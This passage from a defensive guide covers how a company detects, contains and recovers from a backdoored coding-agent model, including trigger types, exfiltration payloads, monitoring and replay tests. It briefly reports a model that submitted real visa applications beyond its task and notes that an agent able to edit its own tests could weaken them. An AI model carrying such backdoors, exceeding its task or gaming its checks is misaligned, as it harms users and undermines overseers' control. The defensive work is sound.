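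The company also needs to know whose key signed the model. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* lists four ways to sign: with a raw key, with a certificate the signer made, with a certificate from an established authority, or through Sigstore, a service that ties the signature to an account. A raw key carries no information about its holder. With Sigstore, the person checking must name the account they expect. This matters because a counterfeiter can sign too. The researchers who uploaded a doctored GPT-J under a name one letter away from EleutherAI's could have signed it under that name. The signature would have been valid, and the check would have failed only if the person checking had named EleutherAI's account.

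Attackers can also steal the ability to sign, as the operators of the Miasma worm did. The example company should therefore keep its private key off the server that stores the weights, preferably in a hardware device, which OpenSSF's *model-signing 1.1.1* tool supports. It would check the base model's signature on arrival, if the publisher provides one, and sign its fine-tuned model after testing. Its server would refuse to load anything that failed the signature check, so an attacker who overwrote the weights there would also need the key.

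None of this helps if the software skips the check. In September 2026, AIR Security disclosed a flaw in four major coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes how plugin marketplaces pinned each plugin to the hash of a reviewed version, but the agents never verified that the code they received matched that hash. The example company can test its own check by altering one byte in a copy of the weights and confirming that the server refuses to load it.

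A signature is also only one of several records that could come with a model. In a discussion of the OpenSSF project, a developer posting as ralphbean distinguishes signatures from provenance attestations, which describe how the model was built, and bills of materials, which list components such as training datasets. Maruseac and colleagues described adding training-data sources to OMS as future work. That would help an investigator, who still couldn't tell from a list of a million web pages which one contains poison.

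AI agents may help check weights that lack a trustworthy signature. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that frontier agents can identify the anomalous edits left by its Lazarus technique. This finding concerns direct edits to weights, not backdoors that training has spread across the network.

### Fine-tuning data deserves the same review as code

The example company already requires a second person to approve changes to its code. It should do the same for its fine-tuning set, because a doctored ticket can change the agent's behaviour just as a doctored code file can change the product. The company would record the source of each example and who added it, and nobody could approve their own additions. These controls address poisoned fine-tuning data and make an insider attack harder.

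OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, guidance from a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of security risks, recommends version control for datasets. If the company keeps every version, it can see exactly what changed between two rounds of training, including a few dozen tickets added by an intruder who stole a password and then signed out.

Reading the examples takes time, but not an impossible amount. If the company adds 3,000 tickets and a reviewer spends two minutes on each, the review takes 100 hours. The reviewer also has an advantage, because an attacker usually needs dozens of poisoned examples. Suppose the attacker needs 50 and the reviewer has only a 5% chance of noticing each one. The chance of noticing at least one is

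1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

This calculation is optimistic because it treats the 50 chances as independent. Doctored tickets probably resemble each other, so a reviewer who misses the first may miss the rest. The calculation also assumes that a reviewer who finds one bad ticket will search for others like it instead of just deleting it.

Limiting the number of tickets from each customer would also help. If the company accepted no more than ten per customer, an attacker who needed 50 poisoned examples would have to control five customer accounts.

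Review works less well against examples that look harmless one at a time, like those that taught a model to behave as the murderous Terminator, and it does nothing about the base model. OWASP suggests avoiding some of the problem by keeping information from users in a searchable store instead of training on it. The agent would look up old tickets when it needed them. A malicious ticket could still mislead the agent, but the company could simply delete it.

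### Acceptance tests after every update

A company uses an acceptance test to decide whether to deploy a model. The example company should test its agent on tasks from its own repositories, with its real file paths, and repeat the tests whenever the weights, adapter, chat template or agent software changes. An earlier pass is poor evidence about a retrained model, because a backdoor that seemed to be gone can return.

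Some triggers are easy to test for once someone has thought of them. Help Net Security suggests checking for length triggers by comparing equivalent requests of 500 and 5,000 tokens. The company could check for date triggers like the one in *SilentCall* by running its tests with the clock set forward a few years.

Such tests apply to every route because they examine the finished system rather than its history, but they can't rule out a trigger that nobody tried. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a summary by a company that sells security training, calls behavioural testing alone "a weak assurance" for this reason. The enterprise should store each result with the model's hash to show which version passed.

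### Records that link prompts to actions

Suppose that in March a customer finds a flawed login check that the agent wrote the previous October. The company needs to know who asked for the change, what the agent read, which model was running and what else that model wrote. For each request, it should therefore keep the prompt, the hashes of the weights and adapter, the output, every tool call with its result, and the name of anyone who approved it.

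The software that runs the agent's commands should write this record. The agent's own summary cannot replace it, as *SilentCall* showed. The agent also needs an account that nothing else uses. NIST's sample text for its Cyber AI Profile, draft guidance on AI for security teams, calls for "unique and traceable identities" for AI systems so that an organisation can connect each system to its actions.

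Storing the records costs little, since a million of them at 100 kilobytes each take up 100 gigabytes. Confidentiality is the harder problem, because the records will contain customers' tickets and perhaps passwords, which makes them worth stealing. The company could reduce that risk by deleting them after 90 days, but it would then have no records from October when the customer called in March.

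Complete records also allow better alarms, because a monitor can compare the agent's commands with the user's request and flag actions outside the task. If a developer asks the agent to correct how invoices are rounded, the company would expect it to read and edit the billing files and run the tests. The monitor should alert the company if the agent opens a file of cloud keys, contacts a server it has never used or edits the login code.

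These records and alerts help the company notice a payload that takes the form of an action, and work out afterwards what a poisoned model touched, but they don't prevent poisoning. They are much less useful when the payload is flawed code in a file the agent was supposed to edit.

### Limits on what the agent can do

Permissions and network rules can stop a payload even if the company never learns that its model is poisoned. The example company's agent needs to edit one set of repositories and run tests, which it can do without access to the live billing database or the keys to the company's cloud accounts. It can run its commands in an isolated environment that can reach only the code repositories and an internal store of approved software packages. A command to download a script from an attacker's server would then fail.

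An attacker may still get data out through a permitted destination, for example by making the agent write a password into a code comment. The company can reduce this risk by keeping passwords where the agent can't read them.

OWASP's 2026 list, as HackerDNA summarises it, recommends a test by the programmer Simon Willison called the "lethal trifecta". An agent is in danger if it can do all three of the following: read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these abilities prevents an attacker from stealing data through an injected prompt. If the model is poisoned, cutting off untrusted content isn't enough, because the harmful instruction is already in the weights. Removing access to private data or the outside world still prevents the theft. The test doesn't cover a flawed login check, which an attacker can exploit even if the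 agent has none of the three abilities.

The last limit is human approval. People who must approve every action soon stop reading the requests, so the company should require approval only for actions with serious consequences: installing a package, contacting a new address, deleting data, or changing code that handles logins, payments or permissions. The person approving should see the actual command or code, not just the agent's summary.

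For sensitive code, the company can also use a second model to review the change. That model should come from a different publisher, since two copies of the same base model may share a backdoor.

### The same working day with these controls

In the earlier example, the company's agent wrote a flawed login check one morning and ran an attacker's script that afternoon. The base model already contained the backdoors behind both actions when the company downloaded it. The signature check would have passed because the publisher signed the poisoned weights, and a review of the tickets would have found nothing because they were clean.

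Because the acceptance tests include the company's own file paths, they would probably expose the backdoor before the company deployed the agent. If the tests missed it, the network rule would block the download. The analyst would then see a request to fix a bug next to a command that contacts an unknown server, and would have good reason to suspect the agent.

The morning's backdoor is harder to stop because the agent has permission to edit the login check and the edit involves no network connection. A person would have to approve the change because it affects logins, but they might miss the flaw. The company's best additional protection is a set of tests, written by its own staff, that try to sign in with wrong passwords. The agent should be able to run those tests but not edit them, or it could weaken them along with the code.

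### When the company only rents its model

A company that rents a model cannot use any control that requires access to the model's weights. It can still control much of what an agent does, because a rented model usually acts through tools that run on the company's own systems. Limits on permissions and network access, approvals and most records therefore work as they would with a model the company hosts itself. The company depends on the supplier for everything that happens before the model's answer arrives.

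Help Net Security advises asking suppliers how they control the sources of their training data and how they detect poisoning. A customer that rents the model behind its coding agent could ask several more questions.

| Question for the supplier | Evidence worth asking for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How do you look for poison in training data? | A description of sources and filters, and results of tests with planted poison | Poison that the filters missed |
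| Who can change the weights in use? | Access rules, approval by two people, signature checks whenever a server loads the weights | A model that was already poisoned when the supplier signed it |
| Will you tell us before the model changes? | A fixed version number and a notice period | Whether that version is really the one answering |
| Do you train on customers' prompts? | A contract term that excludes the customer's data | Poison in data from other sources |
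| Who outside your company has tested the model? | The testers' report, including whether they had the weights and training data | Triggers that the testers did not try |
| Will you investigate a suspicious answer? | A named contact, a deadline, and a promise to keep training data and old checkpoints | Whether the investigation finds the cause |

The last question matters because investigators may need the weights and the training data, and a customer renting the model has neither. NIST lists clarifying responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users as future work, so for now the customer and supplier have to assign them in the contract. A small customer may have to accept the supplier's standard terms, but it can still choose between suppliers by what they already publish, or keep sensitive work away from the model.

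The customer can also give the model the same few dozen tasks every week, including some that use the customer's own file paths, and compare the results. If the share of flawed answers jumps while the version number stays the same, the customer has a specific change to ask about, though the cause may well be an ordinary update. If the model was poisoned from the beginning, the comparison will show no change, so the customer also needs to check the first set of answers for flaws.

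### What current guidance asks for

Three publications come up most often in this area. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks risks and recommends protections. ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, is a database of attacks on AI systems. NIST's Cyber AI Profile adapts the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI.

| Guidance | Latest version and status | What it contributes on poisoning |
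|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | 2026 edition, published in August 2026 | A ranking, in which poisoning is fifth, and practical measures |
| MITRE ATLAS | Updated monthly, so it has no final edition | Attack techniques, matching protections and real cases |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft of December 16, 2025; NIST was still preparing the next draft in August 2026 | Security outcomes that fit into an existing programme |

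OWASP's 2025 entry on poisoning gives the most direct instructions. Its ten measures include recording where data came from, vetting data vendors and watching for anomalies during training. Some fit poisoning badly, such as the tenth, which is meant to reduce hallucinations. None of the ten mentions signatures or human approval. OWASP covers the lack of approval for irreversible actions under "excessive agency", which means giving an AI system too many functions or permissions, or too much independence. A company that read only the poisoning entry would miss some of the most useful protections against poisoning.

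OWASP (2026) published the new edition on August 3. Poisoning fell from fourth to fifth, and excessive agency rose from sixth to third. According to HackerDNA, the poisoning entry now includes corruption of the documents a model retrieves, which NIST's taxonomy classifies as indirect prompt injection. A company that uses both OWASP's list and NIST's taxonomy should check which meaning of "poisoning" each requirement uses.

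ATLAS is more useful for planning tests than for choosing controls. It grew from 66 techniques and 26 mitigations in September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025) to 84 and 32 by November (Vectra AI, *MITRE ATLAS explained*). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) announced monthly releases and a filter that sorts techniques by the evidence behind them. The lowest level, "feasible", covers techniques that have worked in a research or academic setting. A security team can use the filter to separate laboratory results from attacks it is more likely to meet. The team should record which version of ATLAS it used, since the list may change within a month.

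*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) divides the subject into securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Poisoning falls mainly under the first. The same group's *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (2026) lists requests for consistent terms and more specific guidance, which are meant to inform the next draft. NIST's April roadmap showed an initial public draft and another workshop before the final version, so companies should not yet treat the profile as a settled standard.

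In a sample entry from April, NIST gave separate, traceable identities for AI systems priority 1 on the draft's three-level scale. It rated the same control "minimal" on another scale it was considering, which would measure how far AI differs from traditional cybersecurity on each point. Giving an agent its own account is important, but security teams already know how to do it.

NIST is also writing more detailed sets of controls, called overlays, for particular kinds of AI. In April it was drafting the overlay for predictive systems and planned to follow it with overlays for generative AI and agents by early 2027. The example company shouldn't wait for them before restricting its agent's permissions.

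### Should ordinary attacks come first?

There is a good case for spending first on defences against intrusion and prompt injection, since the example company could face either at any time. Conventional attacks on AI tools keep happening, while planted backdoors have no publicly confirmed victims. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that two malicious versions of a Microsoft package for building agents were stealing cloud credentials. This was malware and had nothing to do with a model's training, despite the word "poisoned" in the headline. In a prompt injection case from October, the security company Forever Security found an instruction file in a Downloads folder designed to make Codex install a malicious package.

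Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's analysis, explains that practitioners' votes counted for three-quarters of OWASP's ranking of LLM risks and recorded incidents for one-quarter. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. Prompt injection ranked first, although it would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes its explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

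Defence can't explain the lack of known model poisoning cases, because few companies have strong defences against poisoned models. Poor detection might explain it, since OWASP drew its incidents from public vulnerability databases, which won't include a backdoor that nobody has noticed.

The better reply is that the company doesn't have to choose between the three risks for most of its spending.

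| Control | Intrusion | Prompt injection | Model poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions and network limits | Restrict a stolen agent account | Restrict what an injected instruction can do | Restrict what a payload can do |
| Human approval | Can stop a thief who uses the agent's account | Can stop a harmful action | Can stop a harmful action and may catch flawed code |
| Linked records and alerts | Show unusual use of the account | Show the text that carried the instruction | Show which model version acted |
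| Inventory and signatures | Reveal altered files | Little help | Reveal replaced weights, but not earlier poison |
| Review of fine-tuning data | Catches examples an intruder added | Little help | Catches some poisoned examples |
| Backdoor scanning | No help | No help | Finds some backdoors |

A rough calculation shows how much this overlap matters. Suppose that in a given year the company has a 20% chance of a serious intrusion, a 10% chance of a serious prompt injection and a 0.5% chance of harm from a poisoned model, and that each would cost $1 million. A list of permitted network addresses prevents a fifth of the intrusions and half of the other two. Its expected benefit is

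(0.2 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.005) × $1,000,000 = $92,500.

A backdoor scanner that prevents half of the poisoning harm is worth

0.5 × 0.005 × $1,000,000 = $2,500.

The figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever poisoning is much rarer than the other two attacks. Poisoning accounts for less than 3% of the network list's value, so the company would want the list even if it thought poisoned models didn't exist. The scanner's value depends entirely on the chance of poisoning. If that chance were 5%, the scanner would be worth $25,000. An attack could also cost far more than $1 million if the company had to check every line its agent had written for a year.

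The example company should therefore begin with its agent's permissions, network access, approvals and records. An inventory and signature checks are cheap enough to add soon afterwards. The company should review its fine-tuning set before the next round of training. Specialised scanning can wait, unless the company uses a model that a stranger has modified. Such a model may have no trustworthy signature to check, and replacing it with the original publisher's version would probably be a better use of the money than a scanner.

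## What should a company do when it suspects a poisoned model?

Suppose a customer reports in March that the example company's billing software let someone in with the wrong password. According to the company's records, its coding agent wrote the faulty login check the previous October. An ordinary mistake is the most likely explanation. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents, 95% of which involved no attacker. The incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before companies used coding agents, so the figure is only a rough starting point.

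One flawed login check does not change this much. Suppose the company starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance that its model has a backdoor that responds to this file path. Such a backdoor would produce the flaw half the time, and a clean model would produce it 2% of the time. After seeing the flaw, the chance of a backdoor is

(0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 2.4%.

At 2.4%, suspending the agent for a day is worthwhile only if another day of poisoned work would cost more than about 40 times as much as a day without the agent. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a proportionate first step is to stop the agent from editing login code immediately and investigate before suspending it entirely. If the odd output was an action, such as a connection to an unknown server, the company should suspend the agent at once.

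### Stopping the agent without destroying the evidence

To suspend the agent, the company should disable its account but not delete it, because deleting an account can also delete its records. It should cancel the agent's access tokens and end every running session, including scheduled jobs and copies on developers' laptops. Before anyone switches off the agent's machine, the security team should disconnect it from the network and copy its disk and memory. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity rapidly. These are much easier to build before an incident.

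If the agent ran an attacker's script, the attacker may now have another way in that doesn't depend on the model. The company then has an ordinary intrusion as well, and should replace every password and key the agent could read.

Staff trying to fix the problem may accidentally destroy evidence by deleting a strange ticket, installing the latest version of the model, or clearing the agent's saved notes. The company should stop these changes, suspend automatic deletion, and copy the evidence.

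| Evidence | What it can help establish |
|---|---|
| Weights, adapter and chat template, with their hashes | Whether someone changed the files after the company approved them |
| The prompt and everything the agent read, including saved notes | Whether an injected instruction or a false document caused the output |
| Agent software version, model settings and system date | The conditions a replay has to reproduce |
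| Tool calls, their results and network records | What the agent did and where any data went |
| Every version of the fine-tuning set | Whether the poison came from the company's own tickets |
| The supplier's training data, old checkpoints and version history | Whether the problem began before the company had the model |

The company should hash these copies, lock one set away and investigate using duplicates. On the first day, it needs to ask the supplier in writing to preserve the supplier's own evidence. Staff should not ask the suspect agent to explain itself or to search the logs, because its answers would come from the model under suspicion.

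### Replaying the case

The investigators next try to reproduce the flawed login check. They give the same model the same request, files, documents, settings and date, on an isolated machine with fake passwords. A language model usually chooses its tokens partly at random, so they should repeat the job about 50 times. If the flaw never appears, the model probably produces it in fewer than 6% of runs under these conditions. October's flaw may have been a rare chance result, or the replay may be missing something that contributed to it.

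If the flaw returns often, the investigators can change one component at a time.

| Change | Likely cause if the flaw mostly disappears |
|---|---|
| Replace the ticket's text with a plain summary | Prompt injection, or a trigger in the ticket |
| Disconnect the document store and saved notes | A false document or memory |
| Restore the original chat template | A tampered template |
| Use the supplier's previous version | A fault or poison that arrived with the update |
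| Rename the file path | A trigger in the path |
| Use another publisher's model | Something particular to the suspect model |

Suppose the flaw appears in 24 of 50 runs with the real file path and in one of 50 with the path renamed. If the path made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a million experiments. But a path can affect a clean model too. The word "demo", for example, may reasonably lead a model to treat security as unimportant. The investigators should try several other names and run the same tests on an unrelated model. Poisoning becomes much more likely if the flaw is more frequent only in the suspect model, and only when the path contains the company's own name.

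A change to the ticket's text is harder to interpret, because the text could contain an injected instruction or a trigger. An injected instruction has to tell the model what to do, even if the attacker has hidden or encoded it, and it will often work on other models. A trigger can be meaningless because the model has already learned what to do. Reading the ticket and giving it to an unrelated model will usually show which one it contains.

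Investigators who change one component at a time can miss a backdoor with two triggers, since removing one trigger leaves the other in place. They should therefore also add the suspected component to a set-up that behaves normally. If the flaw then appears, that component is enough to cause it.

A company that rents its model can change the ticket, the documents and the path, but it needs the supplier to restore an old version. If the previous version doesn't have the problem, the company knows when the problem began but not whether it was an accident, since an update can introduce either poison or an ordinary fault.

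### Why last month's model may be no safer

All the company's fine-tuned models share the same base, so if the base was poisoned, they all are, and going back to last month's model to get developers working again won't remove the poison. Testing the base model alone may not reveal the poisoning, because a backdoor from pretraining can be unusable until clean training has taught the model to act as an agent.

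A more reliable test is to train four small adapters, using two base models and two sets of examples.

| | Suspect base model | Another publisher's base model |
|---|---|---|
| The company's tickets | Flaw returns if either is poisoned | Flaw appears if the tickets are poisoned |
| Newly vetted examples | Flaw appears if the base is poisoned | Flaw should not appear |

A positive result here is stronger evidence than a negative one, because the number of poisoned examples needed to corrupt a model varies between models. Doctored tickets might corrupt the suspect base model but have no effect on the other publisher's.

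If the tickets poisoned the model, the company needs to find the last clean version. With 16 saved versions, it could test the middle one, rule out half of them, and repeat, which takes four rounds of tests. This works only if every version after the poisoning shows the flaw. Backdoors sometimes disappear during training and return later, so the company should test all 16 if it can.

### Tracing what the model produced

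Withdrawing the poisoned model doesn't undo the changes it made to the company's product. Suppose the company accepted 6,000 changes from the agent while it trusted the model, and 240 of them affected logins, payments or permissions. People should read all 240, which would take 180 hours at 45 minutes each.

Reviewers could check a random sample of 300 of the remaining 5,760 changes. If they find no planted flaws, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the remaining changes contain one, which still allows for more than 50 flawed changes. This assumes that the reviewers would recognise a flaw. They shouldn't rely on tests the agent wrote.

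If the replay revealed a trigger, the company can search its records for requests that contained it and review the resulting changes first. The search should include partial versions of the trigger, because these often work too. The company should not assume that the model has only one backdoor. It must also check old releases, because some customers may still run a version with a flawed line that developers have since deleted.

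The company should also check the agent's decisions. If the agent marked bug reports as harmless, a person should reopen the ones about security. Decisions are harder to trace than code, because an employee who relied on the agent's summary may have recorded only the conclusion.

If the company also used the agent's accepted fixes to train other models, it should remove all of those fixes from the training data, including the ones that look harmless. In the Anthropic experiment with owls, one model passed on a preference to another through lists of numbers alone. Any model trained on the agent's fixes is therefore suspect, and so is everything that model produced. The investigators keep following these links until they find no more suspect models or outputs.

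### Replacing or retraining the model

The company should normally assume the poisoned weights can't be repaired and choose a replacement according to where the poison came from. Training the poisoned model a little more on clean data costs little and causes only a short interruption, but it often leaves a backdoor partly working. It is most effective when the company already knows the payload.

If the base model was poisoned, the company should choose one from another publisher and fine-tune it on vetted examples. If only the tickets were poisoned, it can remove the doctored ones and fine-tune the clean base again, because continuing from the poisoned checkpoint would keep what the model learned from them. If someone replaced the weights on the company's server, it can restore its signed copy once it has found out how they got in. If the cause was an injected instruction or a false document,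 the model needs no repair.

Sometimes there is no good substitute, for example because the model does a specialised job. The company could then temporarily use the model only to suggest changes, without letting it run commands or edit files, and have a person write the final code. This is slow, but it at least separates the model's output from the product.

The new agent should pass the usual acceptance tests and new ones based on the trigger the company found. The company can then restore the agent's permissions in stages, starting with permission to read files. NIST, NSA and CISA list verifying and strengthening containment as the step to take before an agent resumes work.

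Other companies may be running the same weights, so the example company should also tell the publisher and the hub that hosted the download. It should send them the trigger privately, because if it published the trigger straight away, anyone could learn how to activate the backdoor at companies that had not yet replaced the model.

### Is it legally a breach?

A company can't wait for the full investigation to decide whether it must report the incident, because some reporting deadlines are only a few days long. Not all laws define a breach as unauthorized access, so a company may have to report even if no one broke in.

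| | EU data protection law (GDPR) | US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Personal data breach | Cybersecurity incident | Serious incident |
| What counts | A breach of security that leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or unauthorised disclosure or access | An unauthorised occurrence on or through a company's systems that jeopardises their confidentiality, integrity or availability, or that of the information on them | An AI incident or malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of fundamental-rights law |
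| Who reports | The organisation that decides how and why to use the data | Companies that file reports with the SEC | Mainly providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Usual deadline | 72 hours after becoming aware, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material, meaning important to investors | 15 days after becoming aware, or less for the gravest cases |

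The GDPR covers accidental as well as unlawful harm to personal data, so a company may have to report an incident even if the agent had permission to open the file. Whether it must report depends on what happened to the data.

The SEC's definition depends more on the word "unauthorised". A poisoned agent's edits are probably unauthorised even though the agent has permission to edit code, because the company gave that permission for work on its product and not for an attacker's purposes. The SEC also said when it adopted the rule in 2023 that an accidental occurrence can be unauthorised. Even if the event counts as an incident, the company files a report only if the incident is material.

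The EU AI Act is the only one of the three that mentions poisoning by name. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to include, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning and model poisoning. It uses "model poisoning" more narrowly than usual, to mean manipulation of pre-trained components used in training. This duty to protect the system is separate from the duty to report serious incidents, which depends on the harm, whether or not there was an attacker.

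Those high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the law postponed the rules to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The main duty to report serious incidents covers only high-risk systems, so it will presumably have little effect before those dates. The European Commission published draft guidance on that duty in September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

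A coding agent for billing software would probably not count as high-risk. The publisher of its base model may still have to report serious incidents, because the Act also requires this of providers of the most capable general-purpose models.

The GDPR may change too. The European Commission has proposed extending the reporting deadline from 72 to 96 hours and limiting reports to higher-risk incidents, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that EU member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package in October 2026, but the package is not yet law. A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) expects the extra day to make little difference to most companies, because their first reports contain few details either way.

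### Two cases with the same poisoned model

Suppose the agent ran the attacker's script and uploaded a folder of support tickets to an unknown server. The tickets contained the names, email addresses and bank details of people in the EU. This unauthorised disclosure of personal data creates an obvious risk of fraud, so the company has to notify its data protection authority. If it became reasonably certain of the disclosure at 10 a.m. on Tuesday, it has until 10 a.m. on Friday to do so. It will probably have to tell the affected people too, since the risk to them is high.

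The company doesn't have to know by the reporting deadline whether the cause was a backdoor, a prompt injection or an ordinary intruder. It can report what it knows and add the rest later. If it was only storing and processing some of the data for customers, it must tell those customers without undue delay, and they decide whether to notify the authority.

In the other case, the same agent writes a flawed login check, but the company's tests catch it before release. Nobody signs in with a wrong password and no personal data is lost, changed or exposed, so this is not a personal data breach under the GDPR. The cost of replacing the model is unlikely to be material to investors, and the agent is not a high-risk system, so the company may have no duty to report under any of the three laws. A contract, an insurance policy or another law could still require a report.

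The answer could be different if the company had already shipped the flawed check. It would then have to look for sign-ins that used the flaw, on its own systems and with its customers' help. If a stranger had used the flaw to read billing records, that would be a personal data breach. If the company found no sign of this, it might have only a vulnerability to fix, but it couldn't be sure unless it had kept the sign-in records.

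### What official guidance lacks

The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA exclude actions directed by an adversary from their definition of a "control incident", and a footnote confirms that this exclusion covers intentionally backdoored models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that fits the definition much better. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications without being told to.

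The distinction makes sense for statistics, since a planted backdoor and an agent that exceeds its task call for different prevention. A company that doesn't yet know which problem it has can still follow the practices on evidence, shutdown and recovery. These practices are voluntary and, according to NIST, NSA and CISA, may also apply to companies that deploy agents.

Other NIST work makes a similar distinction. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop in May 2026, separates attacks on AI systems, including data poisoning, from harm caused by misuse or malfunction. Its working definition of an attack covers harm to any other system that the AI system "enabled and/or created", which would include the billing software the example company's agent helped write. But the harm must also occur "without lawful authority", which raises the same difficulty as the SEC's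 "unauthorised".

Anthropic and Microsoft have both told NIST that existing definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to a review of comments in the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026). However, NIST's general definition of a cybersecurity incident also covers violations of security policies. The example company can therefore write a policy that forbids the agent to act outside its assigned task. A poisoned agent that uploads a file would then clearly violate the policy, even though its account has permission to open the file.

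NIST published its report on the workshop, which had more than 400 participants, as IR 8621 on November 2, 2026. The report examines gaps in how organisations prepare for and respond to AI incidents. NIST's summary lists future work on an update to its general response guide, resources for model developers, monitoring and evidence collection, information sharing, and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users. A company with a poisoned model needs most of these, since neither it nor its supplier has standard instructions on what evidence to keep or share with the other.

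*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, is due for an update. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) notes that the guide does not assume defenders use AI, and asks which real incidents should motivate new guidance. That question is hard to answer for poisoning because no company has been publicly confirmed as a victim.

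US reporting arrangements are also unfinished. In October 2026 a White House task force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process. Hoefer writes about AI labs and doesn't say whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model, as the example company does, would count as a developer.

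The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) gives more specific advice, but a written plan is not enough. A report by The Future Society (2026) on an international roundtable found that "response capacity exists on paper only". The example company could test its capacity by training a harmless backdoor into a spare copy of its model, such as one that adds a particular comment to the code. Its staff would then have 72 hours to find the cause and list every file the model changed.
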